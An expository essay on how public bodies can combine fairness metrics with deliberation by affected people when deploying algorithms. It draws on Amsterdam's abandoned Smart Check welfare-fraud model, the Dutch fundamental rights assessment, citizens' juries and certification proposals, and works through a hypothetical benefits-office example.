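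Surveys, consultations and expert reviews are cheaper than deliberation, and officials sometimes present them as equivalent to it. A survey can reach thousands of claimants and is the best way to find out how many missed a rent payment, but it records what people think before they have heard anyone else's reasons. In a consultation, the city publishes a plan and collects comments, and the people who comment may never hear one another or get an answer. Members of an expert ethics committee do exchange reasons, but they are not the claimants who wait four weeks for their money.

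### Why ask the people affected?

One argument for consulting claimants is that they know things assessors don't. Outsiders also tend to misjudge what claimants want, according to a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. The researchers asked more than 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether they would accept less accurate decisions about welfare benefits if AI made them faster. Benefit recipients were less willing than other people to make that trade. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how willing recipients would be, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An official who relied on intuition, or on a poll of all residents, could therefore choose a faster and less accurate tool than claimants want.

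But the researchers learned this from a survey, so it is a reason to ask claimants, not necessarily to deliberate with them. Deliberation is more useful when nobody yet knows what to ask. A claimant might mention that the letter announcing a hold frightened her into withdrawing a valid claim. Another might say the same thing happened to his sister, and staff could then count the withdrawals.

Another argument is that claimants should have a say even if officials already know everything claimants could tell them. A surgeon must ask for a patient's consent even when she can predict exactly what the patient will choose. The city can't get consent from each claimant separately, because it can't run a different system for each, so a collective say is the nearest substitute.

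Critics of this argument point out that claimants already vote in city elections and that taxpayers have a stake too. But claimants are a small minority of voters and bear nearly all of the delays. The argument could justify giving claimants a seat on a panel, a vote or a veto, so it leaves unclear how much of a say they should have. It is also hard to limit who else gets a say. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that if everyone a decision might possibly affect deserves a say, almost everyone deserves a say in almost everything.

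The remaining argument is that written reasons help people who never attend the meeting. If the city writes that it accepts 400 delays because the errors it catches pay for two extra clerks, a claimant or journalist can check whether it hired the clerks. A risk score of 15 gives them much less to dispute. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin developed a version of this idea for health insurers deciding which treatments to fund. They wanted insurers to publish their reasons, to rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and to allow appeals, with some way to enforce these requirements. A committee of experts could meet them without including any patients, so someone persuaded only by this argument should ask for published reasons and a right of appeal before asking for a panel.

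### The Dutch fundamental rights assessment

The Netherlands has one of the most thoroughly tested tools for discussing an algorithm before using it. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team from the organisation that wants to use the algorithm meets to discuss 57 questions and writes down its answers.

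The questions come in four parts. In the first, the benefits office would explain why it wants the tool, which public values are at stake, what law permits it and who is responsible. The second part covers the data and the algorithm, and the third covers how staff will use the output and how this will affect citizens. In the fourth, the team would decide which fundamental rights the tool affects and how seriously, whether the tool is effective, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. The team would answer these last questions in words, and they are close to the ones a court asks in a proportionality test.

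Affected people have a small place in this process. A table of suggested participants in the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) lists the project leader and the legal adviser for all four parts, but an interest group and a citizen panel for only one part each. The Government of the Netherlands' official web page, *Impact Assessment Fundamental Rights and Algorithms* (2022), describes the result as a dialogue between professionals.

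*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 trials in 2023, mostly in municipalities but also in organisations such as the tax administration and the education inspectorate. The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with three to twenty people per session. Participants who had expected little were always pleasantly surprised, and many valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made their choices. In some cases the discussion exposed serious ethical problems unrelated to fundamental rights, and the team had to take the case back to the people responsible.

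Participants in the trials found the process slow, struggled to get everyone into one room, and often couldn't tell when an answer was good enough. Some organisations asked what a citizen panel would add. Straatman and colleagues warn that teams may treat the assessment as a formality. They stress that a bad result is a reason to change or abandon an algorithm, but that doing well on the assessment doesn't amount to approval.

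These findings come from organisations that volunteered, and the evaluators had a stake in the outcome because Utrecht University had designed the instrument and helped run the sessions. The findings show that officials found the discussions worthwhile, but not that any algorithm did less harm as a result.

In a later evaluation, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of a Dutch consultancy, examined the 570 answers in ten completed assessments from five public bodies. Four assessments were of high quality, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. In three of the ten, the evaluators couldn't work out what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which makes it hard to judge whether anyone needs it. When asked how open they could be about the way an algorithm works, several teams replied only "very open". In the part on fundamental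 rights, 46 per cent of the answers were complete and 35 per cent were incomplete.

Teams that included lawyers, data specialists, ethicists and managers often answered questions about effects on citizens from the organisation's point of view. A team like that at the benefits office might answer a question about what happens to claimants by writing that the tool "improves the efficiency of checks". This supports inviting claimants to take part, but only indirectly, because nobody has compared assessments written with and without them.

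Blijden and colleagues judged only whether answers fitted the questions and were consistent, since they couldn't check the facts behind them. They also found that a poorly completed form could follow a useful conversation, and all the organisations said they had started such a conversation. The ministry had approached dozens of organisations, but only five supplied documents. Those five may well have been the most confident in their work, so the average assessment could be worse. Some interviewees said the discussion can come too late to ask why the organisation wants an algorithm, because it already has one. Utrecht University and the research firm Dialogic have since produced a new version of the instrument.

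### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam carried out one of these assessments for Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications, as the Dutch government's Algorithm Register records under *Researchworthiness*. The city also took many other steps that experts on responsible AI recommend, including bias tests, a data protection assessment and meetings with representatives of benefit recipients. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. The most detailed accounts are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reprints the MIT Technology Review article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the data analysis.

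Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. Amsterdam wanted to do better than the national government had. Its caseworkers checked every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first check, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Officials hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from having to repay benefits they should not have received.

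The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It didn't use gender, nationality or, in the end, age, and the designers also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had deserved investigation. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation.

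Officials also had to decide what a fair model would look like. The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained for the first version show how much depended on this:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
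| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, closing the gap on one measure generally opens a gap on another. The city made a defensible ethical judgement when it chose the second measure. A needless investigation hurts the person investigated, and officials wanted each group to carry an equal share of that burden.

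### The council's objections

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, the predecessor of today's advisory council. Its 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. One of them, Anke van der Vliet, had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s and recalled that the members distrusted the plan from the start. They had not changed their minds after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop.

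The city's own account of the project, on Openresearch.amsterdam, summarises their objections. The members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

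The city removed age and some other variables but carried on. In May 2022 it tested the model on recent applications, without affecting the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

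The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among applicants who hadn't deserved it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had found between risk and characteristics more common among non-Western applicants. The gap in how often each group was wrongly flagged almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

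Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality couldn't guarantee fair treatment of groups such as migrant women. The city still piloted the project on live applications in 2023. Elected council members learned of it only in March of that year, after staff had worked on it for years.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, it increased the number of investigations instead of reducing it, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

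Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could no longer directly compare the model's bias with theirs.

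Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because returning to the old process was also a decision. Van der Vliet said the members had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

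Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Participation Council soon afterwards, in January, explaining that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The explanation doesn't mention Smart Check. The city set up the new advisory council a year later.

### Could better metrics have answered the objections?

Some of the objections were partly about facts. Staff could test whether using age led to more wrong flags for older applicants, and drop the variable if it did. The pilot also flagged too many people, probably because the model's threshold was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they normally dealt with. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would have fixed this, though not the new bias.

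Bias against the overlapping groups De Zwart describes can also be measured in principle, but the groups soon become too small for reliable estimates. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and whether they are over 40 gives 16 groups of about 100 people each. If the true rate of wrong flags in a group is 10 per cent, chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16 per cent. A city would need many more applicants, or several years of data, to detect a moderate bias against one such group.

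Better data could have made the objection about proportionality more precise, but could not have settled it. The 3 per cent figure was for fraud, while Smart Check looked for incorrect applications more generally, so staff could have given the members a more relevant number. But people who agreed on 7 per cent could still disagree about how many errors a city must find before it may score everyone who asks for help.

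Metrics were even less useful for judging democratic control. The city could have had a perfectly unbiased model and still have told its elected council about it years too late. Council member Elisabeth IJmker thought the many protocols had obscured questions such as when profiling is justified, which she called "something you cannot put into a checkbox". De Zwart questioned the model's aim, asking why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had never applied.

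Both sides can cite this case. Benefit recipients and advocates recognised the danger of discrimination before the city had run any tests on recent applications, and their advice changed the model. But when they asked the city to stop, it continued for another 20 months, until measurements suggested that the model was biased. The same measurements also showed that the caseworkers were biased, which would otherwise have remained a suspicion.

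The case can't show that deliberation leads to better decisions. Nobody knows how a better-calibrated Smart Check would have performed after another year, or whether applicants are better off with the caseworkers. The process was also a weak form of deliberation, because the city had already decided what to build and was free to ignore the answer. Amsterdam was also unusually open. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, so people in a similar dispute there would have had fewer facts to use.

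### Evidence from other fields and from AI companies

The best evidence on whether participation improves decisions comes from environmental policy. The US National Research Council reviewed it in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) and concluded that participation done well improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and can build trust between the parties. It also found that participation done badly may bring none of these benefits and can make matters worse. Success depended partly on whether the agency running the process had a clear purpose, enough money and staff, and a commitment to use the results.

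The review drew partly on a study by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, who coded 239 American cases. In most of the cases with relevant information, participants improved the decision. This finding may overstate the benefit of participation, because agencies willing to listen may also have been better run in other ways, and people are more likely to write up a process that went well. Still, the evidence is much broader than anything available for AI, and it counts against the fear that participation usually makes decisions worse.

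Researchers who study AI have mostly found weaker forms of participation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) analysed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects asked people for their views on parts of a system, while the developers kept the larger decisions, including whether to build it. *Going Public* (Groves et al., 2023) interviewed 12 people from commercial AI labs and related fields. They believed in participation, but described it as expensive, scattered across teams and at risk of exploiting participants. Companies had little incentive to be open about it, and it gave participants no power over decisions. Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are across the industry, although people who favour participation have no obvious reason to understate its influence.

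Companies have occasionally asked the public to help write a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules, and it showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on the company's own rules. The participants influenced the model, but they voted without discussing the proposals and had no say in whether the company should release it.

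Citizens' juries come closer to real deliberation. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) organised two in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared AI systems that were accurate but hard to explain with systems that were easier to explain but made more mistakes. For medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, they favoured accuracy. For screening job applicants and for a criminal justice decision, they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy, partly because explanations help people learn and challenge biased decisions.

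This is useful evidence against a single formula for trading accuracy against explanation. It also suggests that ordinary people can handle such questions, since the jurors distinguished between uses and gave sensible reasons for doing so. But the cases were hypothetical, so the verdicts affected nobody, and a jury drawn from the general public can't show what claimants in particular would say.

### Objections and replies

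The most common complaint about participation, that it consults people without giving them power, comes from people who favour it. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, arranged forms of participation on a ladder and classed consultation without power as tokenism. Amsterdam's Participation Council fits that description fairly well, since it lost on the question it cared about most, but it had some influence because its members did get variables removed. A city can reduce the problem by announcing beforehand which decisions are still open and then answering each recommendation in public. If it has already signed the contract, it would do better to say so than to convene a panel.

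Taking part is also a burden for people who have little time or money to spare. A claimant may have to arrange childcare, miss shifts and talk about debt in front of strangers. Amsterdam's ordinance provides an allowance up to the tax-free limit for volunteers, while the officials they meet receive salaries. Proper pay would help if the benefits office didn't deduct it from the claimant's benefits. Even with pay, the city shouldn't ask the same few people to take part in every decision.

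Organised groups can take part more easily than individuals, but they may not speak for everyone. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, thought the whole Participation Council would never have supported it because there was too much emotion about the benefit system. The members may instead have seen previous systems fail and had good reason to be wary. But a claimant who has never met an advocate might have welcomed a tool that promised fewer home visits. Amsterdam's limit of one seat per organisation helps address this, as does choosing claimants by lot. The ordinance also bars former members of the Participation Council from joining the new one, which makes room for new people but excludes those who learned most from Smart Check.

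Two panels may disagree about the same tool, so a claimant's chance of a delay may depend on where she lives. Deliberation doesn't reliably remove such differences. For his doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) asked residents of Montréal to rate streets from photographs. They agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria but left real disagreement on others. In a later workshop, residents compared images from two versions of an AI model, and 1,100 of their 2,100 judgements were neutral. Mushkani argues that cities should record such disagreement and indecision instead of averaging them away.

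Some variation between cities is acceptable for the benefits office. One city's panel may prefer a few long delays with emergency payments, while another's may prefer many short ones. But no panel may vote to flag people by nationality, because a majority can't waive someone else's right. A claimant should be able to challenge such a decision in court.

Many officials doubt that lay people understand the technology well enough. Some participants in the Dutch trials complained that others knew too little and slowed things down, but most of the participants were officials and developers. Diberardino and colleagues want a wide range of people to help tell harms from wrongs, which doesn't require knowing how a model works. The Participation Council needed no training in statistics to object to using year of birth. Judging whether reweighting would work did require some, so its members needed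 an independent expert who could explain it and was accountable to them.

The time and money that deliberation requires are a harder problem. A five-hour assessment with ten people takes 50 hours of staff time. A five-day jury of 18 takes 90 days of participants' time, and the organisers must also pay for facilitators, witnesses and a room. A national government with hundreds of algorithms can't do this for each one. Participants in the Dutch trials said that even the shorter assessment was not feasible for every potentially high-risk algorithm, and all of them wanted a quick scan to identify the cases that needed it. Straatman and colleagues also suggest that municipalities using the same algorithm coordinate their assessments. A quick scan would make deliberation practical, but someone would have to set its threshold, and claimants would have no say over an algorithm that fell below it.

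All of this assumes that the affected people can be identified, as the claimants can for a benefits tool. A model that could help someone start a pandemic endangers everybody. No group has special experience of that harm, so the argument from local knowledge largely doesn't apply. Everyone still has a claim to a say, but a panel can include only a tiny sample of billions of people. Choosing the panel by lottery is more suitable here than it was for the benefits office, because there is no small group whose members a lottery is likely to miss.

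People who are not yet born can't take part. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to imagine living there in 2060 and to argue for the interests of people at that time. Those groups gave more weight to long-term measures than groups speaking for the present. Wales has a commissioner whose job is to promote the interests of future generations. Both arrangements rely on living people's guesses about what their descendants will want. The descendants can't correct those guesses, and they will know the reasons for the decisions they inherit only if someone records them.

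## Combining measurement with ethical judgement

A benefits office that wants both sound figures and a proper hearing for claimants has to decide who does what, in what order, and whose answer stands when the figures and the hearing conflict. Researchers have proposed several designs that settle these questions in advance. Public bodies and charities have tried some of them, but others have not been put into practice.

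### Taking turns

The oldest of these designs comes from *Understanding Risk*, Stern and Fineberg's 1996 report for the US National Research Council. At the time, American agencies usually treated describing a risk as the last step of a scientific assessment, in which experts summarised their findings for officials. The report's opening chapter, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, calls this view "seriously deficient".

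The committee proposed an "analytic-deliberative process", which alternates between expert analysis and deliberation. Officials, experts and affected people first discuss which decision they face and what they need to know. Experts then investigate and report back, and the group may interpret the results, ask for more or change the question.

Deliberation comes first because scientists can do good work on the wrong question. In East Liverpool, Ohio, engineers ran test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but this only increased the controversy. Better emissions data could not address some neighbours' fear that, by the time the results arrived, the owners would have invested so much that the government could no longer refuse permission.

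A negotiation over drinking water in 1992 and 1993 went better. Chlorine kills microbes but leaves by-products that can cause cancer, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) saw a trade-off between two risks. The National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* recounts that some negotiators replied that removing organic matter from the water first would reduce the need for chlorine. They asked for evidence, and 23 experts briefed them. The new data suggested that protecting water sources would help but not be enough. The negotiators never agreed on how to describe the problem, but they agreed on what an acceptable solution had to achieve and proposed both a prevention rule and limits on the by-products.

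Participants who doubt a figure can ask for more analysis, but more analysis won't resolve a disagreement about how important the figure is. The committee therefore advised participants to agree beforehand on a rule for settling these disagreements, such as a majority vote or a right for any two members to block a proposal. The agency decides when to end the discussion, and public officials make the final decision and can override the participants. After citizens persuaded California to pay more attention to who bears environmental risks, the governor distanced himself from the project's findings.

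Organisations have used versions of this process. When Florida Power Corporation was looking for a power station site, its outside advisers wanted the plant near already damaged land, to spare unspoilt areas. The company's experts had not listed that criterion, which then strongly influenced the choice. But the National Academies acknowledge that nobody carefully evaluated many of their examples, and that success had no clear definition. The process is also expensive, and their committee recommended its fullest form for relatively few decisions.

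### Measures made with the people they describe

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, apply a similar idea to the measures themselves. They start from thick concepts, such as well-being, which describe and evaluate at once. In their view, researchers who want to measure one have three options:

- They can turn it into a technical term. The city could define "hardship" as any payment more than seven days late, without claiming that this is what hardship really means.
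- They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it. Some researchers defend surveys of life satisfaction as democratic, because people judge their lives by whatever matters to them.
- They can settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect.

Alexandrova and Fabian favour the political process, especially for public policy, because a measure that guides policy gives its designers power over other people. They point out that those who call life satisfaction a democratic measure never asked the public whether it captures what people mean by well-being.

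They tried their approach, known as coproduction, with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. According to the Bennett School, about 1,500 people who had experienced financial hardship first answered a survey about what well-being meant to them. Researchers, senior staff and people with experience of hardship then developed a theory of "thriving" and a way to measure it. Turn2us' *Lived experts lead on developing a new way of tackling poverty* (2021) reports that 16 people with such experience contributed, besides the survey respondents. The group concluded that income alone is not enough to thrive, and that health, housing and social conditions matter too. The charity now applies the model throughout its operations, according to What Works Wellbeing's *Discussing co-production in wellbeing policy and practice*. The project shows that coproduction is feasible, but it does not show that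 the resulting measure improves people's lives.

The argument relies on "procedural objectivity", which Alexandrova defends. On this view, a measure can contain values and still be objective if its designers have exposed those values to scrutiny by people with different views, whereas many people think an objective measure must contain no values. Her example is an online poll in which the UK's statistics office asked citizens what should count towards national well-being. Such scrutiny makes it harder for experts to slip in their own values unnoticed, but it gives less protection against a mistake that everyone shares, such as the low expectations of claimants who have always received their money late.

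If the city's hardship figures improve while claimants report that life has got worse, coproduction gives the city a reason to reconsider the measure. Researchers, service providers and participants in a Canadian mental health project likewise revise their choices in light of the results. Frequent revision would prevent the city from comparing one year with the next, so it should keep using the old measure alongside the new one for a while.

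Ohnesorge makes the main objection in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*. Early earthquake scales only ranked earthquakes, as five-point severity scales only rank harms. One had ten levels, with criteria ranging from instrument readings to "general panic". Ohnesorge argues that seismologists came to measure earthquake size precisely only by setting aside what mattered to the people affected. If the same is true of well-being, a scale that follows claimants' values may not measure anything precisely.

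Ohnesorge is right that the pilot projects have not shown otherwise. But the city can manage without such a scale, because it can count missed rent payments and withdrawn claims separately. Emergency planners still use scales of local shaking and damage, since they can't tell from an earthquake's size which streets need help.

People also disagree about whose values to use. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues that scientists should generally follow the values of the democratic public, because tailoring measures to particular groups could undermine trust in science. The city could accept part of this argument by letting claimants help choose what to count while the elected council decides how much each item matters.

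### A publicly set failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) separates the two tasks much more sharply. Its proposal for certifying AI systems has two stages.

In Stage One, a public authority sets a tolerated failure rate, δ, and defines the range of inputs that the certificate will cover, such as road images with a certain amount of glare. Levy and Perl want a legitimate public process to justify δ, but they leave the design of that process to others.

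In Stage Two, testers take a sample of inputs that the system classifies correctly and make many small random changes to each. They record how strongly the system then favours the leading wrong answer. From the spread of these scores they estimate how often such a change would produce an error, and average the results across the sample. The system passes if:

estimated failure rate + margin for sampling error ≤ δ

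The developer can then claim, with a chosen confidence such as 99 per cent, that the failure rate on the agreed inputs is no higher than δ. Testers don't need access to the system's inner workings, and anyone can challenge the claim by repeating the test.

The developer can't adjust δ after seeing the result. A system that fails gets no certificate, however useful people think it is. People who still object to a system that passes have to challenge δ or the range of inputs, or rely on other rules. The certificate doesn't cover fairness, explanations or inputs outside the agreed range.

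Another, less obvious gap is that the testers start from correct answers, so they measure whether the system is stable, not how often it is wrong to begin with. The city's tool could wrongly flag 400 people every year and still pass, as long as small changes to a claim rarely altered its correct answers. The council would have to certify the rate of wrong flags instead.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure per billion hours, borrowed from aviation. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for any distribution of results but is very cautious. A margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence would require about 2.3 billion billion sampled images. Even a 1 per cent limit on wrong flags would require about 23,000 sound claims, more than the city handles in two years. A standard method for yes-or-no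 results would need only 459 sound claims, if none was wrongly flagged.

The statistical tools exist, and on small neural networks their estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations. That doesn't show that they are reliable for probabilities as low as one in a billion. They also assume that the scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment, and this assumption often fails when the inputs are text with typing errors. The certification scheme as a whole has not been put into practice. Levy and Perl present the braking case as a proof of concept, and they say no major jurisdiction has carried out Stage One.

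### Scores first, deliberation last

de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, offer public administrators a more comprehensive procedure with five steps:

1. Staff list harms and benefits and measure their effects on well-being. They use questionnaires about people's feelings, their satisfaction with life, and their sense of purpose and growth, which roughly match three philosophical theories of what makes a life go well.
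2. They score each effect for severity, for how avoidable it was, and for whether it would have happened anyway. They divide the scores for benefits by 1.5, because de Fine Licht and Folland hold that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit.
3. They check the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. Full compliance is compulsory for legality, fairness and the possibility of appeal, and failing any criterion blocks deployment.
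4. They eliminate options that are clearly worse. For example, they drop an option that another beats on one value and matches on the rest, or one that is worse under every reasonable meaning of a vague word such as "fair".
5. If several options remain because fundamental values conflict, the people affected and other interested parties discuss them and then vote. The organisation must publish its reasons and allow appeals.

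In one of their examples, a city allocating public housing is left with two systems after step 4. One is more accurate, while the other treats groups more equally. The choice between them can't be calculated, so it must be decided by deliberation.

A mistake in de Fine Licht and Folland's scoring shows why staff need permission to question a number. The formula for a harm is severity × (6 − inevitability) × (6 − redundancy). The scoring key gives 5 for inevitability to a harm that was fully avoidable, and 5 for redundancy to one that would not otherwise have happened. De Fine Licht and Folland score the harm from Dutch welfare-fraud systems 5, 4 and 5, and call it a high ethical concern. The formula gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 out of a possible 125, while an equally severe harm that was bound to happen anyway would score the full 125. Multiplying the three scores directly would give the Dutch harm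 100. An example elsewhere in their paper uses the scales the other way round, so the error is probably in the key. Their verbal judgement was sensible, but an official who trusted the formula would have ranked one of the worst harms near the bottom of the list.

The order of the steps is a more serious weakness. Claimants may join the discussion only after staff have listed the harms, scored them and eliminated some options. If staff leave out the fear of being treated as a suspect, the vote in step 5 comes too late to affect the scores. The National Academies' committee would have involved claimants from the beginning. De Fine Licht and Folland's framework is also untested. They acknowledge that the Dutch example doesn't validate it, and recommend pilot studies.

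### Who is responsible for what

These designs also need named people to carry them out. Many organisations divide risk management into "three lines of defence". In the first line, the people who run an activity identify and reduce its risks. In the second, risk and compliance staff set policies, and advise and oversee the first line. In the third, internal auditors check independently whether the arrangements work, and report to the governing body. In the city, the three lines could be the benefits office, an ethics officer and the audit team, which reports to the council.

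*Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice* (Sattlegger and Bharosa, 2024) examines whether this model suits ethical risks from AI, using 11 interviews and a survey of people responsible for such risks in Dutch public bodies. About 47 per cent of respondents said their organisation used the model, though mainly for privacy and data security. While 94 per cent wanted ethical risks included in risk management, only 18 per cent thought their organisation dealt with them adequately. Some 63 per cent disagreed that duties were clear among the owners, users and developers of algorithms, and only 23 per cent reported independent audits of how their organisation managed these risks.

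The survey was small (72 people started it and 54 completed most of it), and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks, so the results can't show how common these problems are. But people interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so other organisations may well be doing worse.

The model helps an organisation spot a task that nobody owns, but it doesn't determine what a fair decision would be. It also leaves out citizens, whose perspectives Sattlegger and Bharosa want organisations to add. They also found confusion over ethics commissions, which some bodies put in the third line although the commissions advise the first two. If a commission recommends a control and later audits it, it is partly assessing its own advice.

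### The benefits office from start to finish

Suppose the city uses the analytic-deliberative process to decide whether to renew the contract for its screening tool. It convenes a panel of 18, half of them claimants.

The benefits office first asks how to reduce wrong flags. The panel prefers to ask how to find serious errors without leaving people short of money. This broader question brings in the option of paying flagged claims on time and checking them afterwards.

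The panel and the council then agree on rules before anyone sees new figures. The city may delay no more than 1 per cent of sound claims, or 97 a year. The city's lawyers must be satisfied that the tool doesn't discriminate. The panel will make recommendations by majority vote, and the council must answer each one in writing.

Staff find that the tool wrongly flags foreign nationals more often than citizens. The lawyers object, so the supplier has to correct the tool. Suppose the new version has equal rates and flags as many people as before. Staff assume that each missed error costs £1,000 and that the city could later recover 60 per cent of any overpayments. They compare three options:

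| Each year | Hold flagged claims | Flag fewer claims | Pay first, check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound claims delayed | 400 | 50 | 0 |
| Serious errors found | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Extra money lost | £0 | £50,000 | £40,000 |
| People who owe the city money | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Holding flagged claims breaks the 1 per cent limit, so the panel rules it out. Paying first looks better than flagging fewer claims, because it delays nobody and costs £10,000 less. The staff added the table's last row because a claimant on the panel described receiving a demand for £1,000 that she could not pay.

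The figures now conflict with the panel's judgement, so the panel first checks whether it is missing a fact. Staff contact people who have received such demands and find that many borrowed at high interest to repay the city quickly. The panel then asks staff to estimate the loss if people repay in small weekly instalments. Staff expect the city to recover only half the money on those terms, which would raise the loss to £50,000, the same as for flagging fewer claims.

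The two options no longer differ in cost. The panel must choose between making 50 people with valid claims wait four weeks and asking 100 overpaid people to repay the money slowly. It votes 13 to 5 to pay first, reasoning that the 50 would suffer for errors they had not made. The minority would rather leave some errors undiscovered than put poor households in debt, and the panel records their reasons.

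The council accepts the recommendation for one year. The benefits office runs the new system, and the ethics officer reviews repayment terms and complaints. The audit team phones a random sample of claimants and reports to the council. If more than a tenth of the people making repayments fall behind, the panel meets again.

### When the combination fails

One objection to these designs is that they separate facts from values too neatly. This applies most to Levy and Perl's proposal, which assigns values to one stage and measurement to the next. Testers still make choices in Stage Two, such as which inputs to sample, and those choices can carry inductive risk. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* acknowledges that there are judgements at every step of an analysis, and its process lets participants question them.

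A party that expects to lose can use that openness to delay the decision by repeatedly disputing assumptions. The city could limit this by asking analysts to list the assumptions that would change the result. The recovery rate is one such assumption in the benefits case. Paying first is cheaper than flagging fewer claims at the original rate of 60 per cent, but more expensive if the rate is below 50 per cent. The panel could concentrate on assumptions like that and leave the rest to the analysts.

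Measurement may also draw attention away from everything else, even without the manipulation of figures that Goodhart's law predicts. In 1994 the EPA completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin. The committee warned that intense attention to dioxin's link with cancer could distract from other concerns, such as whether it was fair to put another toxic site in a community that already had many. The Dutch survey suggests a similar imbalance. Organisations had relatively well-established duties for testing algorithms for bias, but they often didn't connect these tests to their other ethical assessments.

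*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes three separate gates at each stage of an AI system's development and use. One covers performance and safety figures, another covers law, rights and procedure, and the third covers carbon and water use. Keeping the gates separate offers some protection because, as under Ahn's rule, a good accuracy score can't make up for a violation of someone's rights. Catapang specifies how to evaluate the gates but reports no results. The gates would still miss a harm that nobody had thought to list, such as the debts in the benefits case.

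An organisation may also treat deliberation as a formality, as officials can with the Dutch rights assessment. Attendance records and published minutes would not show this. A better test, suggested by the National Academies' committee, is whether participation could affect how people defined and understood the problem. The city's auditors could ask which option, figure or condition changed because of the panel. In the benefits case, those changes would include the fourth row of the table and the weekly instalments.

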